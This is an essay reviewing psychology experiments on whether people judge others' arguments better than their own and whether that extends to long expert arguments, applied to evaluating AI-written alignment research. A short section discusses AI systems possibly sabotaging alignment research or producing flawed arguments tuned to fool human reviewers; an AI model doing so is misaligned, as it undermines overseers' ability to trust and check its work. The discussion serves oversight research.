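# Does the advantage in evaluating other people's arguments extend from short puzzles to long expert arguments?

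## The claim and what separates a puzzle from an expert argument

Psychologists of reasoning have found that people judge an argument more critically and more accurately when they think it is someone else's than when it is their own. Most of the evidence for this evaluation advantage comes from students and online volunteers working on problems that take about a minute and have a known answer. Scientists, philosophers and journal referees evaluate arguments that may run to a hundred pages, rest on dozens of premises and concern a question that nobody has answered before.

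Whether the advantage carries over to such arguments matters wherever people rely on expert review, particularly in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment theorists often argue about systems that do not exist yet, and no test or proof can settle those arguments.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The best-known explanation of the advantage is the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, whereas the older view holds that people reason to improve their own beliefs and decisions. By "reasoning" they mean only finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion. People make most inferences, such as guessing where a thrown ball will land, without thinking of any reasons.

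Their evolutionary case starts from the premise that communication persists in a species only if speakers and listeners both benefit on average. Speakers can often benefit by misleading, so listeners need some vigilance. They keep track of whom to trust and check new claims against what they already believe. But strict vigilance also leads them to reject true and useful messages that come from strangers or contradict a mistaken belief. Arguments help listeners accept more of these messages. The speaker starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that keeping them while rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it, so the listener can accept the conclusion without having to trust the speaker.

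The theorists expect speakers and listeners to reason differently because they have different jobs in this exchange. In Mercier's review *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments and "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's. His example is a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin wants the one in Brooklyn, so he looks for reasons in its favour, since reasons for the other place would not help him persuade Sarah. He opens with the first decent reason that comes to mind, that his commute would be shorter. Sarah could raise any number of objections, and it is easier for him to answer the one she does raise than to anticipate them all. When she says her own commute would be longer, he replies that she goes in only twice a week. Sarah loses out if she is swayed by a poor argument or dismisses a good one, so evolution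 would favour listeners who ask for good reasons and give way when they get them.

On this account, the producer's laziness does little harm because someone on the other side checks the argument. This depends on the checker being competent, and Mercier adds two further conditions, disagreement and dialogue. People examine an argument most strictly when they reject its conclusion, while arguments for a view that everyone in the room shares tend to accumulate with little scrutiny. Dialogue matters because a person who reads an unwelcome argument alone will think of objections that nobody answers, and may come away more confident in the original view. A specialist reading a long paper is usually alone with it, and may well have chosen it because it came from a like-minded colleague.

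Mascarenhas (2019), reviewing the book in which Mercier and Sperber developed their theory, agreed that it describes a real part of human reasoning. But he argued that psychologists have long used "reasoning" to mean something else, for which the theory offers no better foundation. It is unclear which of these two kinds of reasoning people use to check a long derivation. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, gives the newest short statement of the theory, now called the "interactionist theory of reason", and describes the evaluation of reasons as quick, effortless and largely unconscious. A referee who spends three days checking a manuscript is doing something at least partly different. The evaluation advantage could be real even if the theory's evolutionary explanation for it were wrong, but there would then be less reason to expect it outside the conditions in which psychologists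 have observed it.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but it takes only one line to check that this is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Yet only 32% of people get the problem right, according to a meta-analysis of 118 studies that the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites.

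Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used this puzzle and two similar ones to study how people treat each other's arguments. They first recorded people explaining their answers aloud, then chose explanations of matched length for the right and the wrong answer. One correct explanation was that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10. An incorrect one was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost 10 cents. Next, 42 students in Paris solved the three puzzles and gave their own reasons. After each puzzle, they read one of these explanations in print and were told, truthfully, that it came from another participant.

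In 40 cases, students who had answered wrongly read an argument for the right answer, and they switched in 18 of them (45%). In 35 cases, students who had answered correctly read an argument for the wrong answer, and none switched. So people who had just accepted their own bad argument often recognised a stranger's good one, without tone of voice or reputation to guide them.

The students' own arguments differed from the printed ones in content as well as authorship, so the experiment cannot show whether authorship made the difference. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by giving people their own arguments disguised as someone else's. The perfect record in the 35 cases also came from students who had already solved the puzzle. It is easy to dismiss an argument for 10 cents when you know that the answer is 5, whereas the reviewer of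 a new theory seldom has a known answer to compare it with.

Other work on the same puzzle is less encouraging. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes a study by Meyer and Frederick, who multiplied the prices by a hundred and asked people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10. In another version, the instructions gave the answer as $5 and asked people to enter 5, and 23% got it wrong. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that close to half of the online participants kept the answer of 10 cents even after hearing it was incorrect. Perhaps some of these people were joking or not trying. They also received hints and answers but no arguments, which may be why the Paris students, who did get arguments, look better.

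### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Readers of this research can take away three different things:

- People judge other people's arguments better than their own.
- Judging an argument is easier than producing it.
- People judge arguments well enough for others to rely on their verdicts.

The evaluation advantage is the claim that people judge other people's arguments better than their own. Their judgement may still be poor in both cases. Suppose a researcher notices one in ten of the flaws in her own papers and three in ten of the flaws in her colleagues'. That would be a threefold advantage, larger than most psychologists would expect, but she would still miss seven in ten of the flaws in her colleagues' papers.

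The claim compares the difficulty of two tasks, judging an argument and producing one, regardless of who wrote the argument. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his reasons for optimism about AI alignment in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe there are many problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Leike also gave exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that an encrypted file contains one. He left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world. If a program may contain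 a hidden trap, the reviewer cannot run it to find out, and rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the trap. The reader of an argument about future AI systems also has to judge it without running anything.

How reliable an evaluator needs to be depends on the stakes of the verdict. The Paris experiment shows how far evaluators can fall short. In 18 of the 40 cases, students recognised a solution that they had failed to find, which supports the idea that judging is easier than producing. In the other 22, they kept their wrong answer despite having a correct and complete argument in front of them. A majority vote over the 40 cases would therefore have been wrong, even though the puzzles require only school mathematics.

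The laboratory experiments mainly compare how well people evaluate their own arguments with how well they evaluate other people's. Anyone who plans to let human judgement decide which arguments to act on needs that judgement to be reliable, and evidence that people judge others' arguments better than their own is at best indirect evidence of reliability.

### What changes between a puzzle and an expert argument

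External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds for other people, materials and conditions. Proponents of the argumentative theory have been willing to assume a good deal of it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. They suggested that argument may also help explain how scientific theories spread. That is plausible, but a scientific theory differs from a reasoning problem in at least seven ways, any of which could weaken or remove the advantage.

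- Length. A reader can hold the whole argument for 5 cents in mind at once. With a hundred pages the reader works from a memory of the earlier parts, and has to notice when page 80 conflicts with page 12.
- The number of premises. Mercier and Sperber describe a complex argument as a chain of steps, each of which seems intuitively strong enough. Forty steps that each seem strong enough can still make a weak chain, when every one of them is merely likely.
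- Novelty. Sums are familiar, and everyone has a stock of ways to check them. An argument that introduces its own concepts gives readers no list of the usual mistakes.
- Specialist knowledge. Mercier and Sperber (2019) repeat the classic point that a mathematical proof is as convincing from a scoundrel as from a paragon of honesty, but they add that this holds for "a competent audience". Any adult is a competent audience for the bat and the ball. For some research papers there may be a few dozen competent readers, and some of those helped to write the paper.
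- Hidden assumptions, meaning premises that an argument needs and does not state. The puzzle has hardly any. In a long argument the author may be unaware of them, and a reader from the same field is likely to share them.
- Effort over hours. A puzzle takes so little work that nobody needs to ration it. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, though not the verdict they reach for a given amount of effort. With a long paper, where effort is the scarce thing, reputation could therefore matter a great deal without biasing any single judgement.
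- Ground truth, an accepted way of finding out whether a conclusion is correct apart from the evaluators' opinion. Arithmetic supplies it for the puzzle. It also lets psychologists score their participants, and without it they could measure how critical people are but not how accurate.

Demonstrability is the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. It is closely related to ground truth, but a question can have ground truth without being demonstrable. Events will settle a forecast, for example, but on the day of the discussion nobody can demonstrate that it is correct. Mercier's own survey of group discussion suggests that demonstrability matters a lot. For puzzles like the bat and the ball, he plots groups performing up to roughly three times as well after discussion as individuals do alone. For detecting lies, forecasting, medical diagnosis and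 judicial decisions, the scale of his chart goes up to only about 1.3 times. That smaller gain is still worth having, but researchers could score the answers to all of these questions, which nobody can do in parts of alignment theory.

Demonstrability also depends on time. Trouche, Sander and Mercier quote an older condition for it, that the person with the correct answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others. A few seconds are enough for the bat-and-ball problem, but someone presenting a long theoretical argument may have to teach the audience a subject first.

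### Why the question matters for AI

Leike was optimistic about a plan in which AI systems would produce most alignment research and people would concentrate on evaluating it. Some of this is already happening where people can measure the results. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that AI agents could devise ways to reduce common failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, and that these methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The evaluators could see this from the results on safety benchmarks, without having to follow anyone's reasoning.

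Conceptual alignment research is the part of the field whose claims are hard to check with available experiments or formal proof. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates it from empirical alignment research for this reason, since people have to evaluate it by thinking it over. If AI systems come to write this kind of work, people will have to judge arguments that they could not have written. Readers of papers are often in that position already, but they can usually assume that the author was trying to get things right and makes familiar kinds of mistakes.

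In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that either assumption will carry over, even if AI systems do not deliberately sabotage the research. They worry that developers train these systems on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss where human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and rely on concepts that people cannot follow. In the laboratory, by contrast, the bad arguments came from students saying the first thing that seemed right to them, and nobody had selected those arguments because they could fool a reader.

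This is a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that people can still catch many errors in current AI research fairly easily. They also point out that most sciences can tolerate poor judgement because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, however, a persuasive but mistaken argument that a system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the flaw.

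## Laboratory experiments with short puzzles

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues disguised people's own arguments as someone else's. They borrowed the method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an experimenter has secretly swapped one's choice for another. In an earlier choice blindness study, people stated a view on a moral question, and the experimenters then used sleight of hand to reverse the answer on their form. Participants often missed the switch, and more than half went on to defend the opposite of what they had said.

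### The same argument under another name

For their first experiment, Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The session took about ten minutes and paid $0.70. Participants worked through five syllogisms, each with one premise unstated. For example, they might read that a library owns novels, none of which is in French, and have to decide what follows about the library's books. The answer, that some of the books are not in French, relies on the unstated premise that novels are books. Participants picked one of five answers and wrote down their reason.

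Participants then saw all five problems again. Each came with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer, with a reason for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it. For every problem except the fourth, the reminder was accurate and the experimenters had written the other argument. For the fourth, they switched the two answers, so that participants saw their real answer, and the reason they had typed a few minutes earlier, attributed to the other participant. The reminder told people who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, and people who had been right that they had given the most common wrong one.

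At the end, the experimenters described the trick and asked who had noticed it. They excluded the 53% who said yes and three people whose final choices were hard to classify. The other 108 had apparently judged their own argument without recognising it, and 56% of them rejected it. The group rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers, but also 41% of the arguments for right answers.

This experiment could not show how critical people had been while writing their arguments, so a second one, with 174 people, began with a round of quick, intuitive answers. In the next round, before the trick, participants gave a reason for each answer and could change the answer. Having to give a reason changed little. Most people (141) kept their first answer and 23 changed it, and they gave up right answers about as often (13%) as wrong ones (17%). People solved an average of 2.9 of the five problems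 in both rounds. But the 86 people who did not notice the trick rejected 58% of their own arguments when these were presented as someone else's.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Judged their own argument unawares | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their argument for a right answer | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
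| Rejected their argument for a wrong answer | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Correct before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
| Correct afterwards | 62% | 64% |
| Correct if everyone had rejected every argument | 59% | 57% |

The design produced most of the rise in correct answers, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. The experimenters attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, so these participants could end up right by keeping that answer, without reading any arguments. If all of them had done that, 59% and 57% would have finished with the right answer. Judging the arguments added only four correct answers among 108 people in the first experiment and six among 86 in the second.

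The better evidence is the gap between the two rejection rates, about 25 percentage points in both experiments, because rejecting arguments indiscriminately could not produce it. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent when their own arguments were presented as a stranger's, though they had not done so when writing them.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose you hear only that one of these evaluators accepted an argument, and you want to know how much more you should now trust it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

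odds after = odds before × (share of sound arguments accepted ÷ share of unsound arguments accepted)

In the second experiment, people accepted 57% of their arguments for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones. The ratio is about 1.9, so if an argument had a 50% chance of being sound beforehand, its acceptance raises that chance to about 65%. The first experiment gives a ratio of 1.7 and a probability of 63%. Rejection is about equally weak evidence that an argument is unsound, raising the probability of that from 50% to about 62%. These figures are rough because the experiments included so few people. Pooling the two experiments gives a ratio of 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to probabilities from 56% to 71%.

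The starting odds matter more than the verdict. If only one in ten arguments of some kind is sound, an acceptance from such an evaluator raises the probability that an argument is sound from 10% to about 17%. If five evaluators all accepted an argument, a 50% probability would rise above 95%, provided they made their mistakes independently. They probably don't on problems like these, because people tend to be drawn to the same wrong answers.

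The calculation may somewhat understate the participants' ability to evaluate arguments, because it counts every argument for a right answer as sound. Someone can pick the right one of five options by luck or for a muddled reason, and a reader should reject a muddled reason. The ratio might well be higher with better arguments. Even so, a ratio of 1.9 is too low for a journal to rely on, and these arguments were only a sentence or two long and concerned problems with a provably correct answer.

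### Other explanations for the result

About half the participants noticed the switch, and the main analysis leaves them out. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice. In the first experiment 64% of them did, against 41% of those with a wrong answer, and in the second it was 61% against 30%. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) pointed out in *Discover* that a sceptic could conclude that some of the remaining people were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. If so, the experiments describe the less attentive half of an online sample, and a careful specialist has more in common with the excluded half. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. On most of the problems without a switch, people who noticed the switch also rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could evaluate arguments too. But those arguments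 came from the experimenters, so this doesn't show how they would have judged their own.

A newer worry is that people who seem not to notice a switch often do notice and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people which of two photographs was more beautiful, then sometimes showed them the other one as their choice. Participants objected on 56% of these switched trials, but afterwards they could identify 84% of them, and their pupils had widened even when they said nothing. Up to 33 of the 41 had kept quiet about switches they had seen. This is a serious problem for studies that count only spontaneous objections, but a smaller one for the syllogism experiments, where Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked participants about it directly. When the photograph study did this, all 41 participants said they had noticed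 switches.

People may retain some memory of their own answers even when they honestly report none. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts, and researchers swapped some of their choices. Some participants who could not identify the swap still gave reasons that fitted the text they had originally preferred. If people in the syllogism experiments partly recognised their own words in the same way, they would probably have been more lenient towards them, and the true effect of authorship would be larger than the measured one.

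A harder problem is that authorship and disagreement changed together. When participants wrote an argument, they agreed with its conclusion. When they met it again, the screen showed a different answer as theirs, so they were judging an argument against what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this and favor disagreement as the explanation. In their account, people examine an argument superficially if they accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. (This is closely related to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.) To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to show people their own argument under a stranger's name while they still held its conclusion, a condition Trouche and colleagues did not include.

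In their Paris experiment with the bat-and-ball problem, Trouche, Sander and Mercier chose the printed arguments at random, so some students read an argument for the answer they had already given. Only one of these students changed their mind. Many of them must have had the wrong answer and accepted a faulty argument for it, although they knew that somebody else had written it. If that pattern is general, a referee who already shares the author's conclusion gets little or no benefit from not having written the argument.

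People also tend to keep an answer they believe is their own, whether or not an argument comes with it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, repeated the trick with bare numbers. In the first of four experiments, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw estimates supposedly made by another participant. For one country, their own estimate was labelled as the other participant's, and an arbitrary number was labelled as theirs. In all four experiments, people who missed the switch favoured the number labelled as theirs. There was no argument to criticise, so scrutiny of arguments cannot explain this preference.

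Some of the rejections in the syllogism experiments are presumably of the same kind, which would help explain why people turned down so many of their own good arguments. If every participant either always kept the assigned answer, always switched, or told sound arguments from unsound ones perfectly, the rates in the second experiment would imply shares of 43%, 31% and 26%, respectively. For the first experiment, the shares would be 41%, 34% and 25%. Real people don't divide so neatly into three groups, but on these numbers about a quarter of the participants could have produced all of the measured discrimination.

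The gap between the rejection rates was statistically significant in both experiments (*p* = .02 in each), which included 194 people in total, each judging one argument. The original researchers have therefore replicated their finding once, but no other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication.

Researchers also can't simply repeat the experiment with longer arguments. It works only if people fail to recognise what they wrote a few minutes earlier, and about half of them recognised even a sentence or two about a syllogism. Any author would recognise their own hundred-page paper. The evidence on expert arguments therefore has to come from comparisons in which both the argument and its author differ.

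### When truth wins

Experiments on group discussion have a longer history and larger effects. The classic puzzle in these experiments is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

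Working alone, 10% to 20% of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task. In *Collaborative reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), students discussed it in small groups, and 70% to 80% solved it, according to the summary in Trouche, Sander and Mercier. Psychologists call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning that if one member has understood the problem, the whole group ends up with that member's answer.

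If each person solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *n* people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an individual success rate of 15% and groups of five, that is 56%. Groups on the Wason task did better than this, so some of them must have worked out an answer that no member had before the discussion.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier ran a cleaner test with another puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

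In the first version, people online answered the puzzle alone and then read one argument against their answer. Of 166 people with the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer properly. In a second version, which used a random selection of other participants' arguments, 41 of 83 (49%) switched. Across both versions, none of the 39 people who had solved the puzzle gave up the right answer.

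One of their control experiments shows that people were following the logic. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same argument for "yes" as before. Only one of 26 people accepted the argument. Their task was easy, since their first intuition was now correct, but the wording of the argument alone clearly did not persuade them.

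The group version took place in a classroom in Neuchâtel. Working alone, 22% of the students found the answer. After discussion in groups of three to five, 63% had it, which happens to be what the formula gives for groups of four. All 11 groups in which at least one member had been right adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single student had convinced everyone else. Confidence does not explain this, because in four of the 11 groups the most confident member had the wrong answer.

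Among the online participants, who only read, a single written argument convinced fewer than half of those who were wrong, while in the groups the right answer prevailed every time. This fits Mercier's emphasis on dialogue. The reader of a paper is in the same position as the online participants, although peer review allows a few slow rounds of exchange between author and referee.

The analysis leaves out one group in which a member had found the right answer but the group still settled on "cannot be determined", because the students decided that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, for example widowers or people in civil unions. The researchers called this a defensible position. So even a puzzle of three short sentences had a hidden assumption that some students did not share.

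Groups are also less likely to adopt the right answer when the person who has it cannot explain what is wrong with the alternative. Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds, and on two of them the group adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had it. The third problem was about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like losing what he had gained. Here only 8 of 13 groups (62%) adopted the right answer, and groups often followed the most confident child. Children who had calculated correctly apparently could not explain why the other reasoning was wrong. An older experiment found the same with pairs of adults.

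In other studies, confidence mattered even on easy problems. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve simple mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Trouche, Sander and Mercier deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to prevail, and they describe their results as a demonstration of what people can do, which may differ from what people usually do.

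It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from evaluating arguments. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants competed against each other. Participants learned as much as people in cooperative groups, which the researchers attributed to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. Pooling alone does not seem to be enough, because the right answer spread little in the groups that Claidière and colleagues kept from talking. However, people can learn from payoffs who was right, so payoffs can replace argument when somebody knows the answer and can pay participants accordingly.

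### Which conditions a long argument meets

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent much of his career on the question of when truth wins. His answer was demonstrability, and he and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for it in 1986:

- The group agrees on a conceptual system within which to solve the problem.
- There is enough information to solve it within that system.
- The members who cannot solve it themselves know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
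- The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

The bat-and-ball, card and stamp puzzles all satisfy the first two conditions, because everyone accepts arithmetic and elementary logic and each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it. So does a long proof in an established branch of mathematics. A scientific theory satisfies them in part. Laughlin considered hypothesis testing demonstrable as far as the current evidence goes and a matter of judgement beyond that. Much of conceptual alignment research goes beyond the current evidence. Researchers may disagree about what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal, which is a disagreement about the conceptual system itself, and the AI systems that could supply the missing information may not exist yet.

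The third condition depends on the evaluators. In a study by Levin and Druyan (1993), 13-year-olds gave worse answers to a physics problem after discussing it. The problem required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed, which presumably none of them had learned to do. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the wrong answer may have reflected a better grasp of the physics the children did know, and that they may have settled on it because the arguments for it were better. This is plausible. If the right answer requires a concept that the evaluators lack, careful evaluation can lead them away from it, and everyone who evaluates a new theory may lack such a concept at first.

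Trouche, Sander and Mercier make a similar argument about base-rate problems, which ask how much weight to give the overall frequency of something when judging a single case. Stanovich and West (1999) had found that arguments for the textbook answer to such problems persuaded people no better than arguments against it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier reply that experts have long disputed some of these answers, so untrained people could hardly be expected to settle the matter. This seems a fair defence of ordinary people's competence. But it also means the theory doesn't cover the kind of question on which expert evaluation matters most, where competent people have looked at the arguments on both sides and still disagree.

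Long arguments make the fourth condition harder to meet, most obviously because they take more time, but the stamp problem suggests that people can also lack the ability to meet it. Someone may correctly derive the answer without being able to explain what is wrong with the rival view, and an audience that finds the rival view natural will want that explanation.

Objections are often easier to demonstrate than conclusions. If a referee notices that step 31 of a long proof divides by a quantity that can be zero, she can show this to the author and the other referees in a few minutes, because they need to understand only that step. She can then convince them of the flaw even if nobody in the group could demonstrate that the conclusion is right or wrong. But someone has to find the flaw first. If each of four referees has a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, at least one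 of them will do so 59% of the time. At 5% each, the figure drops to 19%. How well a group evaluates a long paper therefore depends heavily on how often individual reviewers detect flaws, which researchers have measured.

This works when someone can point to the mistake. In a conceptual argument, the weak point is often a premise that one competent reader finds doubtful and another finds obvious. The first reader can't show the second anything that would settle the disagreement.

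## Experiments with everyday arguments that have no agreed answer

Psychologists have also asked people to rate short arguments about abortion, gun control and similar political topics, where premises are often disputed and no calculation can show who is right. These arguments are about as short as the puzzles, so length cannot explain any difference in how well people judge the two. The experiments show how people judge other people's arguments when they have opinions about the conclusion and no known right answer to check against. They do not measure the evaluation advantage directly, because participants did not write any of the arguments.

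### Belief bias in logic problems

The research grew out of older studies of belief bias in formal logic. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students passages of about 80 words in the style of current affairs articles. The students had to assume everything in the passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion followed.

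One valid argument had the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, and its conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. An invalid argument had the same conclusion, but its premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from these premises, because they could hold even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Other arguments had the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive.

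| Share of conclusions accepted | First experiment (24 students) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, when students believed the conclusion, validity made no difference to whether they accepted the argument. The instructions for the third experiment stressed that only conclusions that follow from the passage count, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They were much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they found the conclusion unbelievable.

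One explanation is that people check the logic only if they dislike the conclusion, which Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Trouche and colleagues explained their switched syllogisms in much the same way. But Evans and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause. They had recorded some students thinking aloud, and in about a quarter of the recordings the student worked from the premises to the conclusion. Even in those recordings, students accepted 54% of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. They may have noticed that the premises did not contradict the conclusion and let their beliefs decide the rest. If so, telling a sympathetic reader to check every step would help only partly, since a step in a long argument can easily be compatible with the earlier ones without following from them.

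### Rating political arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) used political claims rather than logic problems. One claim was that abortions should be legal in the United States. In three online experiments, participants rated eight claims on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true", then read one argument about each claim and rated its quality.

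The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for instance that the rate of gun homicides in the United States is 25 times the average of comparable rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, the researchers had 49 people compare the arguments side by side to check whether the good ones seemed better.

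Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the argument. In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, Hedrih (2025) reports that the effect of belief in the first experiment was roughly three times the effect of quality. Stating a belief first might have led people to think they were supposed to use it, so half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same.

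A follow-up, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), compared two kinds of bad argument. Its 152 American participants saw arguments of exactly 75 words. The inconsistent arguments contained a statement against the conclusion between statements for it. One supported keeping abortion legal because it protects women's health and autonomy, but included, halfway through, the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable. The appeals to authority consisted mainly of reports that a well-known person, such as Joe Biden, held the view.

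On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above appeals to authority, a total gap of 1.45 points. Each step on the belief scale changed the rating by about a third of a point, which adds up to 1.95 points between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters of a claim. The strongest supporters would therefore rate an appeal to authority in the claim's favour about half a point higher than the strongest opponents would rate a good argument for it.

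This comparison of the two effects favours belief because it sets the whole range of opinion against the difference between two kinds of text the researchers happened to write. Readers only two steps apart on the belief scale would differ by 0.65 points, less than half the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. If the researchers had made the bad arguments worse, quality would presumably have mattered more.

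The evidence that people favour arguments that match their beliefs is stronger than the evidence for how large this effect is. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025), Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found a maximum belief effect of 1.2 points among 112 people, compared with 0.68 for the difference between good and inconsistent arguments. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (2026), Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues found that attitudes towards immigrants affected how 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration. These teams overlap, but Stanovich and West had already reported in 1997 that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of short arguments better than the arguments' quality did. Eight philosophy experts confirmed which arguments in that study were strong.

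Unlike in the syllogism experiments, belief raised the ratings of good and bad political arguments by about the same amount, so people who agreed with a conclusion were more lenient but no worse at telling good arguments from bad. But in an earlier analysis of this kind of data, reported in the conference abstract *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced the ratings to two categories and used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from leniency. By that measure, people with stronger beliefs discriminated better. Perhaps these people knew more about the topic, but the researchers suspect that the two analyses disagree because they make different statistical assumptions.

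The ratings of the inconsistent arguments also give reason to doubt that readers will notice when page 80 of a paper conflicts with page 12, because participants were fairly generous to texts that argued against themselves within 75 words. However, Deans-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicting statements could all be true. Abortion could protect women's health and also encourage a callous attitude to life, and some readers may have taken the sentence in the middle as an honest admission of a drawback.

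### How far people move towards another opinion

Participants in these studies rated arguments without having to change their minds. In the experiments on life expectancy, Trouche and colleagues measured how far people moved when they saw an estimate that differed from their own:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first says 60 years, sees an estimate of 70 and settles on 62 gives the advice a weight of 0.2. Settling on 65 would give it a weight of 0.5. The average weight on the ordinary questions was between 0.16 and 0.23 in the four experiments, even though the advice was the correct figure. On the switched questions, where the supposed advice was the participant's own earlier estimate, the average was still only 0.22 to 0.39.

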